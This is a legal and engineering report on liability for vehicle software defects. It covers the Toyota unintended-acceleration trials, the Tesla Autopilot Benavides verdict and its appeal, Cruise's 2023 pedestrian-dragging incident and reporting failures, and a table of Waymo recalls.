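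The trial took place in October 2013. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, reported that it was the first of several hundred such cases in which jurors heard extensive expert testimony about Toyota's source code. The main witness was Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist. He and his team had spent about 18 months reading the code in a guarded room in Maryland, where visitors could not bring paper in or out.

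Barr's slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, explained how a single error could cause the crash. The main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. One of them, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. The operating system kept a record of the tasks in memory. If one bit in that record flipped between 0 and 1, a task could stop until the driver restarted the car. If Task X stopped, a different task would still power the throttle motor, so the throttle could stick at its last position, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would do nothing.

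Barr found several ways in which the software could corrupt its own memory. One was an overflow of the stack, a fixed area of 4,096 bytes that programs use for temporary data. If they need more, they overwrite whatever is next to it. Toyota had told NASA that they used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, and some functions could call themselves repeatedly and use more. He also thought the safeguards would not have caught the failure:

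| Safeguard | Purpose | Barr's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of critical data | To reveal corrupted memory | Toyota kept no second copy of the throttle command or of the operating system's key records |
| Fail-safe modes | To limit engine power after a fault | All five ran inside Task X and stopped when it stopped |
| Watchdog | To restart the computer if the software hangs | It could not detect that most tasks had stopped |
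| Monitor chip | To check the main processor from outside | It reacted to a dead Task X only after the driver pressed or released the brake |

NASA had missed some of this because it had been told that Toyota's software always kept second copies and that the 2005 Camry's memory had hardware to correct flipped bits. Barr testified that neither was true, and that Toyota had confirmed the hardware protection to NASA in an email. NASA never received the monitor chip's code. Toyota didn't have it either, because its supplier Denso had written it, and a Toyota engineer testified that the company had not reviewed it.

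The plaintiffs' engineers deliberately stopped Task X in a moving Camry. With cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no safeguard acted for about 30 seconds. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the monitor chip would not intervene until she took her foot completely off the brake, which a frightened driver would be very unlikely to do.

These tests showed what would happen if Task X stopped, but not that it ever had stopped on the road. Barr admitted that he could not identify the specific bug with certainty, and blamed Toyota for not logging software errors. Testing every possibility was also out of the question. With 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped, there are

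$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

combinations, and the effect of each depends on what the car and driver are doing at the time.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised how Toyota had developed the software. Barr had counted 81,514 violations of an industry coding standard, and Koopman cited a rule of thumb that every 30 violations come with about three minor bugs and one major one. By that rule, the code would contain more than 2,700 major bugs. The rule is too crude to explain a particular crash, but it suggests that Toyota's code was poor.

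Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, but Barr disputed this (*Embedded Expert*, 2013). He relied on witness evidence that she was alert and braking, an expert's estimate that the car should have stopped sooner with the throttle closed, and inspections that found no trapped pedal or mechanical fault. The plaintiffs' lawyer was Graham Esdale of Beasley Allen, the firm that also represented the Meltons against GM. Esdale thought the skid marks were decisive, and Koopman (2014) also treated them as a sign that the throttle had been open while Bookout was braking.

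The skid marks show that Bookout was trying to stop, but they do not prove a software defect, because she could have applied the parking brake while her right foot was on the accelerator. An open throttle is consistent with either a defect or pedal error.

The strength of the evidence the plaintiffs needed depends on how common each cause is. Suppose, hypothetically, that wrong-pedal errors cause 50 crashes like this one for every crash that software causes. The evidence would then have to be more than 50 times as likely under a software failure as under a pedal error for software to be the more probable cause. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it is probably much lower for a car that speeds down a highway ramp than for one that lurches forward in a car park, so Bookout's case was stronger than most. The verdict does not prove that Toyota's software caused the other crashes.

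The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which made punitive damages possible. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could set an amount.

The finding of recklessness matters because nobody had shown that Toyota knew of a bug that could open the throttle. The jurors saw evidence that its engineers knew the software was weak. In a company email from September 2007, an employee wrote that fail-safe technology was not in the engineering division's "DNA", and in an internal document the next month, a programmer called the engine software "spaghetti-like". Both documents were written after the car was built, so they are better evidence of a long-standing problem than of what Toyota knew when it sold the Camry. GM's engineers knew the specific fault but misjudged its danger, whereas Toyota's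 knew that bugs of some kind were inevitable, as one of them testified under oath.

Barr also offered the jury reasonable alternative designs. The monitor chip could have restarted the computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the cost per car at zero, since the chip had enough memory and already received the signals. That ignores the cost of writing and testing the change, but Toyota would have paid it only once, whereas GM's better switch would have added about 90 cents to every car. Some alternatives were already in Toyota's 2005 models. The Corolla monitored its stack, and the Prius had a better watchdog.

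### A claim without a reproduced fault

In April 2009, Ida St. John, aged 83, was about to turn right at a stop sign in Columbus, Georgia. She said that when she lifted her foot from the brake, her 2005 Camry accelerated and the brakes would not stop it. The car crossed a schoolyard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She sued Toyota, and her estate continued the case after she died. The case went to James Selna, the federal judge in California handling the Toyota multidistrict litigation.

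Earlier in the month of the Bookout trial, Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go forward. He acknowledged that no single expert had identified a defect and shown that it caused the crash, but held that Georgia law did not require one to do so. He cited *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), in which a federal appeals court upheld the use of expert testimony that did not pinpoint the fault in a van's cruise control. According to midpage's summary of the case, he also considered that the car could not record its own software failures.

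The result is close to the malfunction doctrine, which lets jurors infer a defect from the way a product failed. But that inference was weaker here because St. John's car was about four years old and pressing the wrong pedal was an obvious alternative explanation. Her estate needed the software experts as well as her own testimony, because the experts could show that the car had weaknesses capable of producing what she described. Jurors could also consider alternative designs, such as software that closes the throttle when the driver brakes.

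Selna did exclude an opinion about a specific "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not. Furman applied a similar standard in 2017, when he excluded the theory that GM keys had slipped out of Run and back. The two rulings suggest that plaintiffs don't have to identify the exact cause of a failure but must test their theory if a test is possible.

Even so, St. John's claim was weaker than Bookout's in one respect. Her car started from a standstill, and NHTSA's brake tests suggest that a driver who presses the brake firmly at low speed should be able to stop. Selna had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for her. Like Furman's rulings, his decision can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

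The trial would have been the first of the federal cases, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (2013). Toyota moved to settle the remaining cases after the Oklahoma verdict, and Wu cites legal analysts who thought the verdict was the reason.

### What Toyota paid for

Toyota had already agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to owners who claimed that the scandal had reduced the value of their cars, Insurance Journal reported. That is more than 13 times the $120 million that owners of GM cars later accepted, although GM had admitted its defect and no government agency ever found one in Toyota's software. The two deals covered different cars and claims, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a settlement's size is poor evidence of a defect.

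In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay another $1.2 billion in a deferred prosecution agreement with the same Manhattan prosecutors who charged GM the following year. Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats that trapped pedals and about pedals that stuck. The agreement did not concern software, so a plaintiff cannot use it as an admission that the electronic throttle was defective.

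Prosecutors could prove concealment because Toyota's employees had known about the mats and pedals. Toyota had already paid $48.8 million in civil penalties over the timing of its recalls. NHTSA found in 2010 that the company had waited more than four months to report the sticking pedals, when the law allowed five working days. Prosecutors could not bring the same case over a software fault that no engineer had identified. A company that does not log its software's errors is therefore harder to prosecute for hiding them, though Barr used the lack of logs against Toyota in court.

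### Recorded data and who holds it

Disputes over whether a driver pressed the accelerator now take much less time to resolve. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Marta Avila, aged 76. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. About a month later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, used data recovered from the car to report that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The 2025 car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*).

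Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) states the natural conclusion in its title. The finding is preliminary, and NHTSA is also investigating (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). If it stands, it largely rules out the theory that the software commanded the acceleration. Avila's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). They could still argue that a reasonable design would not let a driver who floored the wrong pedal reach 70 mph on a residential street.

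The Toyota case shows a limit of the recording, which captures the signal from the pedal sensor rather than the position of the driver's foot. If two sensor faults imitated a press of the pedal, as in NASA's first theory, the record would show a press. This possibility is a reason to check both sensors and the car's other data, but without some sign of a fault it is a weak argument against a recording of a pedal pressed to the floor.

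Plaintiffs lose an advantage when cars record more data. St. John's estate benefited because the Camry could not record its own failures. The estate of someone who dies in a car that records more will have to explain the data, and if the data show that the driver was at fault, an inference of a defect from the way the car behaved is unlikely to succeed.

Access to the data therefore matters. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and NHTSA requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading them commercially available. But these recorders typically cover only about the last five seconds before a crash, and they don't contain the camera footage, the software's logs or its interpretation of the road. An automated car may send that material to its manufacturer, and plaintiffs in a Florida case over Tesla's Autopilot alleged that the company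 had lost some of it.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions about Toyota. Two months after publishing its study, NHTSA released some passages it had first withheld as confidential. Barr eventually got much further than NASA because he obtained the code through a court case and lawyers paid for his time.

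Much of modern driving software consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that an engineer can read line by line, so an expert may find nothing like Task X. But if the manufacturer has kept the camera footage and the exact version of the software, engineers could replay the recorded drive through it and see what it does, which nobody could do with Bookout's Camry. The manufacturer would control both the footage and the software, and an over-the-air update may already have replaced the version in the car.

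## Tesla Autopilot: the Benavides verdict

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Tesla's Autopilot was dangerous even when it worked as designed, because Tesla let drivers use it on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. Jean Bookout's experts, by contrast, had to show how Toyota's software could fail. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami agreed with the Benavides plaintiffs, in what Law360 described as the first verdict to find Autopilot defective. Tesla has appealed.

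### The crash on Card Sound Road

In early 2019, George McGee bought a 2019 Model S for his regular 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. Its Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane.

On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving in the dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road with little lighting, where people often walk or stop their cars. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph off the highway. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's limit but leaving Autosteer running. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Over the next minute or so he got no further alerts, and he dropped his phone and reached down to find it.

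The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

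The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and recorded no reason.

Most of these facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what the jury could hear. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing artificial intelligence might count as manufacturing defects, but they had no evidence that the software in McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists two surviving design-defect theories, one about roads and one about driver attention. Bloom also let the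 plaintiffs argue that the car should have warned McGee or braked.

### Roads outside the design domain

Tesla told owners in the manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Card Sound Road has cross traffic, sharp curves and no centre divider, so it was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, but drivers could switch Autopilot on there.

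The plaintiffs' alternative design was geofencing, which uses the car's location to make a feature unavailable outside approved roads. Tesla's software could already tell what class of road the car was on and limit its speed to match. One of Tesla's experts admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to the intended roads in 2019 and had chosen not to. The plaintiffs' best example of a carmaker that used geofencing was General Motors, whose Super Cruise worked only on controlled highways.

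In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answered that SAE's guidance left drivers of Level 2 cars to decide where to use such features. It said that only one of the more than 70 models on sale with driver assistance in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. Tesla argued that the CT6's system, Super Cruise, needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It added that geofencing would have denied drivers a safety feature on roads outside the permitted area and reduced the data Tesla collected to improve its own system.

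The comparison with other cars is a strong point for Tesla, because the plaintiffs' argument implies that nearly every driver-assistance system on sale in 2019 was defective. But in Florida, following industry practice is only evidence that a design is sound. Other makers also generally gave their systems more cautious names, such as "assist".

Tesla's software could already recognise ordinary roads, so under the risk-utility test the main drawback of geofencing was that drivers would lose the use of Autopilot there. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit depends on whether people crash more or less often on such roads with Autopilot on. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs never showed that geofencing would improve safety overall. The plaintiffs said that Tesla's published crash rates did not reflect the true rates.

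### Checks on the driver's attention

Autopilot monitored attention through torque on the steering wheel, the slight twist from a driver's hands. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. But McGee could start a new drive by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he restarted Autopilot after an average of two and a half minutes. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

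The plaintiffs' experts offered two alternatives. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, preferred a camera that watches the driver's face.

Tesla replied that only four cars used such cameras in 2019. It also argued that the steering-wheel check could not have mattered, because McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Finally, it argued that nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in force that day, since a stricter rule would have changed the timing of all his earlier strikeouts.

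Bloom called the point about timing persuasive but left it for the jurors to weigh. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more attentively so he could keep Autopilot, or have kept misusing it and probably been locked out on the day of the crash. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted its own suspension policy.

Her reasoning doesn't account for drivers who learn to avoid suspensions by keeping a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, which is roughly what McGee was doing when he crashed. A camera could have detected that, so it fits the facts better than a suspension does, although cameras were much rarer at the time.

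### A car that saw the Tahoe and did not brake

According to Cummings, the car detected the stop sign when it was 61 metres away, which it would cover in about 2.2 seconds at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second). Assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needed

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{27.7^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 48 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. So a car that braked by itself at that moment could have stopped before the sign. An alarm would have helped less, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have used up 42 of the 61 metres before touching the brake. Moore testified that a timely alarm or automatic braking would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

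Tesla's answer was that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Makers designed emergency braking at the time to avoid hitting the back of a vehicle in the same lane, not the side of one parked beyond the end of the road. Tesla said that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to gather data and could not control the car. Braking for every object outside the lane would also have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. And McGee was pressing the accelerator, which told the car to go. (The two sides disputed whether this had disabled the emergency brakes.)

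Bloom let the theory go to trial because of Florida's consumer expectations test. The state's supreme court does not require an injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design, so it was enough that a reasonable buyer might have expected a warning or braking. But Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked in these conditions, and the plaintiffs did not name another car that would have stopped. This looks like the weakest of their design theories, and they could lose the verdict over it. Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if just one of the theories that went to the jury lacks support in the evidence.

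Tesla used the phrase "state of the art" differently from the asbestos makers in *Beshada*, who said that nobody had known of the danger. Florida tells jurors to consider what was technically possible when the maker built the car, and Tesla argued that nobody had yet built a better one.

### A distracted driver as a foreseeable risk

Nobody disputed that McGee was at fault. Tesla argued that he was the only cause of the crash, because he could have dropped his phone in any car and other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Both experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say otherwise.

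Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not need that certainty. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial factor in the injury but need not be its only cause. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Jurors could therefore infer that he took a risk he would not have taken in an ordinary car.

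In the GM cases, the parties disputed physical events, such as whether the key had moved. McGee's car had recorded its speed, its warnings and the position of the accelerator. That left less to dispute about the events and more about what he would have done in a car with a different design, which better recordings cannot settle.

Florida's consumer expectations test covers a product used as intended or "in a manner reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer", so a maker may be liable for misuse it could predict. McGee ignored the manual, but Tesla's software had logged his inattention 23 times and never imposed more than a brief interruption.

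Tesla warned that this reasoning would punish innovation, because any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a reckless driver. The concern has some merit, since a manufacturer that fears liability might leave out a feature that saves lives. But a seat belt protects careless drivers too, whereas a Level 2 system is safe only if its driver pays attention. Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, had acknowledged that people can become complacent when a highly automated system seems reliable.

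### Warnings and advertising

An obvious weakness of the failure-to-warn claim was that McGee had never read the manual. In Florida, a person who does not read a warning usually cannot claim that it was inadequate. Bloom applied an exception for warnings that the maker has made hard to reach. Tesla provided the manual only electronically, on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that drivers had trouble finding the relevant parts.

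The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. But Florida courts expect a warning to name the harm that could follow, such as death or serious injury, and these messages did not. Judge Bloom thought they were closer to instructions than warnings.

Tesla also argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. Whether that was obvious depended partly on what Tesla had told the public:

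- In a commercial that aired before McGee bought his car, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the film, and one car crashed while it was being made.
- In September 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path and that braking probably worked better with Autopilot on than off.
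- Two days before the crash, Musk suggested that Tesla might need to check for hands on the wheel for only about another six months.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. This made no difference to this part of the claim, because the test is what a reasonable person would have understood. But negligent misrepresentation requires reliance, and Bloom dismissed that claim because neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said.

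Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had used Musk's predictions about future cars to condemn an existing one. That complaint is fair for the remark about hands on the wheel, but in 2016 Musk was describing braking technology that Tesla already had or was about to release. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), Bloom also criticised the plaintiffs for taking statements out of context, which she called "misleading" and "manipulative".

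Tesla's own research suggested that some drivers were confused. In a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. A maker that sells hundreds of thousands of cars should expect thousands of its customers to make the same mistake, though Tesla can argue that 93% understood.

### The crash data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of keeping the Autopilot data from McGee's car away from the Florida Highway Patrol. Before the trial, the court rejected their argument that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith and found that its conduct had not harmed them. The jurors still heard about the dispute, which Tesla now calls a "sideshow" that prejudiced them.

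That complaint became harder to make in October 2025, when Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The appeal judges could still decide that the jury should not have heard the evidence, but they are less likely to see it as a false accusation.

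The documents that GM gave Brooke Melton's family also left out the 2006 change, but the family's lawyers could discover it by comparing two switches. The data from McGee's car existed only as files, and the Benavides plaintiffs needed a specialist to recover them.

### The recall

NHTSA began to investigate Autopilot in 2017 and later widened its inquiry. It concluded that people trusted Autopilot too much because the system combined weak checks on drivers with a high degree of control over the car. The agency found crashes involving all versions of Tesla's hardware in which the driver had acted late or not at all. It also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading.

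In December 2023 Tesla responded with a voluntary recall of about two million cars, carried out through an over-the-air update. Cummings thought this remedy would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot by then. But Tesla did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened another investigation to find out whether the recall had worked, and counted 20 crashes in updated cars.

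GM could check its repair by testing the torque of the new switch. A remedy for driver inattention has to change how people behave, so Tesla can learn whether its remedy works only by observing drivers afterwards. Twenty crashes are not enough to judge the remedy without knowing how far the cars had driven and how often similar crashes happened before it.

Tesla argued that the recall was inadmissible, in line with the general rule against using later safety improvements to prove fault. Bloom avoided the question in her ruling on punitive damages, holding that the plaintiffs had enough evidence without the recall.

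### What Tesla knew

In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla crashed while on Autopilot. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect when drivers are not paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

GM took years to connect the slipping key with the airbags, but Tesla had a written warning from federal investigators more than a year before it sold McGee his car. The danger, that people stop watching when a machine does most of the work, took no engineering insight to recognise. Nothing in the Model S had broken or fallen below its specification. Tesla could hardly plead ignorance, as GM did for the early years of the switch, so it argued that managing the risk was the driver's job.

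To win punitive damages from a carmaker, a Florida plaintiff must show "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find this because Tesla had been warned, could have used geofencing but declined to, and had made public statements that arguably hid the risk. The plaintiffs said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot anywhere so that it could collect more data.

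Four months earlier, a Florida appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), which also concerned a 2019 death in a Tesla on Autopilot. It refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages and found Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and compliant with all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom considered *Banner* different because the appeals court had ruled at an earlier stage, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

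Tesla says the two records were materially identical. If so, it has a serious argument, because a federal court applying state law is expected to reach the same result as a state court. *Banner* is probably the biggest threat to the $200 million.

### The verdict and the driver's share of fault

The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensation is therefore

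$$0.33 \times (\$59 \text{ million} + \$70 \text{ million}) \approx \$42.6 \text{ million}$$

Tesla alone owes the $200 million in punitive damages, which brings its total to about $243 million. The company had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla does not have to cover McGee's 67% share of the fault, because a defendant in Florida pays only for its own share. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him, Fortune (2025) reported.

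The result would have been very different if McGee had sued. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states, a driver found 67% at fault, as McGee was, would collect nothing. Florida was an exception when Benavides's estate sued in 2021. Under its rule at the time, an injured driver with $10 million in damages and McGee's share of the blame would have collected $3.3 million. Florida changed the rule in 2023 and now gives nothing to someone who is more than half at fault.

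The verdict is of limited help to Tesla owners. In a Level 2 crash, jurors will often assign most of the blame to the driver, as they did in Benavides, and in most states the driver's own claim would then fail even if the jury found Autopilot defective. The driver's fault would not count against a pedestrian or a person in another car.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

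Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies urged the court not to require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

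Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Florida law normally caps punitive damages at that ratio. Three times the full $129 million in losses is $387 million, far more than the jury awarded, so the cap makes a difference only if it applies to Tesla's 33% share. Tesla argues that it does. It also argues that constitutional due process limits the punitive damages to no more than that share, and that the losses should be reduced to $69 million.

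| Possible outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Due process limits the punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
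| No punitive damages, and losses reduced to $69 million | $22.8 million | None | $22.8 million |

The court could also order a new trial or rule that Tesla is not liable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida bill that would have limited this kind of liability stalled in the state senate in March.

Unlike the jury's verdict, a published ruling on appeal would bind federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A ruling on due process would apply to punitive damages under any of those states' laws, but if the court ruled on design defects, it would only be interpreting Florida law, and Florida's own courts could reject that interpretation.

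### Earlier cases and the buyers' class action

Until then, Tesla's crash suits had often ended in dismissal or a settlement, Fortune noted, and the company had won two jury trials in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a kerb. In the second, over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, the jury found no manufacturing defect. In April 2024, just before another trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, whose Model X had hit a highway barrier in 2018.

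Hsu and Lee's family blamed the car for steering off course, which the driver or a mechanical fault might also explain. McGee's car stayed in its lane until the road ended, so the Benavides jury did not have to find that Autopilot had made a steering error. Benavides was also, according to Marquette Law School, the first such case in which the victim was a third party, so Tesla could not blame the person who was suing.

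Tesla has had more success against owners who were not injured. In a California class action, buyers claimed that it had misled them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, decertified the class, so each buyer must now sue alone. Decertification does not settle whether Tesla's statements were false, but few people will pay for lawyers and experts to recover the price of a software option.

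The owners of recalled GM cars never got a ruling that they had lost money either, but they negotiated as a group and still got $120 million.

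## Cruise and Waymo: reporting and recalling defects in driverless cars

Tesla could put most of the blame for the Key Largo crash on George McGee. Cruise and Waymo ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, so they had no driver to blame when the software failed. They also owned the cars and held the recordings, which makes it easier to establish when each company knew of a defect and how it responded.

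### The Cruise crash

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 and was still its majority owner in 2023. On the night of 2 October that year, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked too late to avoid running her over and stopped with her underneath.

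Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after a serious collision but to pull over after a minor one, to avoid blocking traffic. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before a wheel fault caused by her body made it stop.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical causes. Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but that the software never tracked them as part of a person. It concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

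The Nissan's driver caused the first impact, and Cruise perhaps could not have prevented the second. But Cruise would have had a weak defense against liability for the extra harm from the dragging.

### What Cruise left out

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash and left officials to notice the dragging themselves. Bad internet connections kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and Cruise's staff did not tell them what they had missed.

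Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA as well. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and at the time they had to report a crash this serious within a day. Cruise also told journalists that its car had braked hard to lessen the impact, and did not correct that account after it learned of the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later.

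Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, found no proof that the company had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Valukas, hired by GM, had reached much the same conclusion about that company. Prosecutors later obtained more damaging admissions from both companies. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

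GM's failure to report its ignition-switch defect from 2012 to 2014 lasted far longer than Cruise's failure, but it is easier to explain innocently. Knowledge of the switch was spread across departments, and its investigators spent months looking for a complete explanation before they told NHTSA anything. Cruise had the whole event on video and could see without engineering analysis that its car had dragged someone. Better logging would not have prevented Cruise's failure, which was a lack of candour.

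### The recall, the penalties and GM's exit

Cruise recalled 950 cars on 7 November 2023, 36 days after the crash, and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, roughly 0.2% of the $935 million that GM paid the federal government over the switch. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, collected $112,500. NHTSA collected $1.5 million under a consent order that also required extra reporting, and Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Fortune reported that Cruise had also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. No court ruled on whether the software was defective,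 so the case, like the Melton settlements, set no binding precedent.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned within a month, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company never reopened its driverless service. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and shifted the work to driver assistance. GM cited the cost of building the business and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason. GM had never needed a permit to keep Cobalts on the road. An agency that can take a fleet out of service overnight has much more power over a company than one that can fine it $35 million two years later.

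### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has filed at least eight recalls since early 2024. The last column shows the time from the first event in Waymo's account to its decision to recall or, for the closed-lane recall, to the filing date.

| Recall | Cars | What happened | What Waymo changed | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Software | 58 days |
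| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Software and maps | 15 days |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Software | About 29 months |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software | 71 days |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into a flooded road | Limits on where and when cars run | 4 days |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeway driving suspended, then new software | 58 days |
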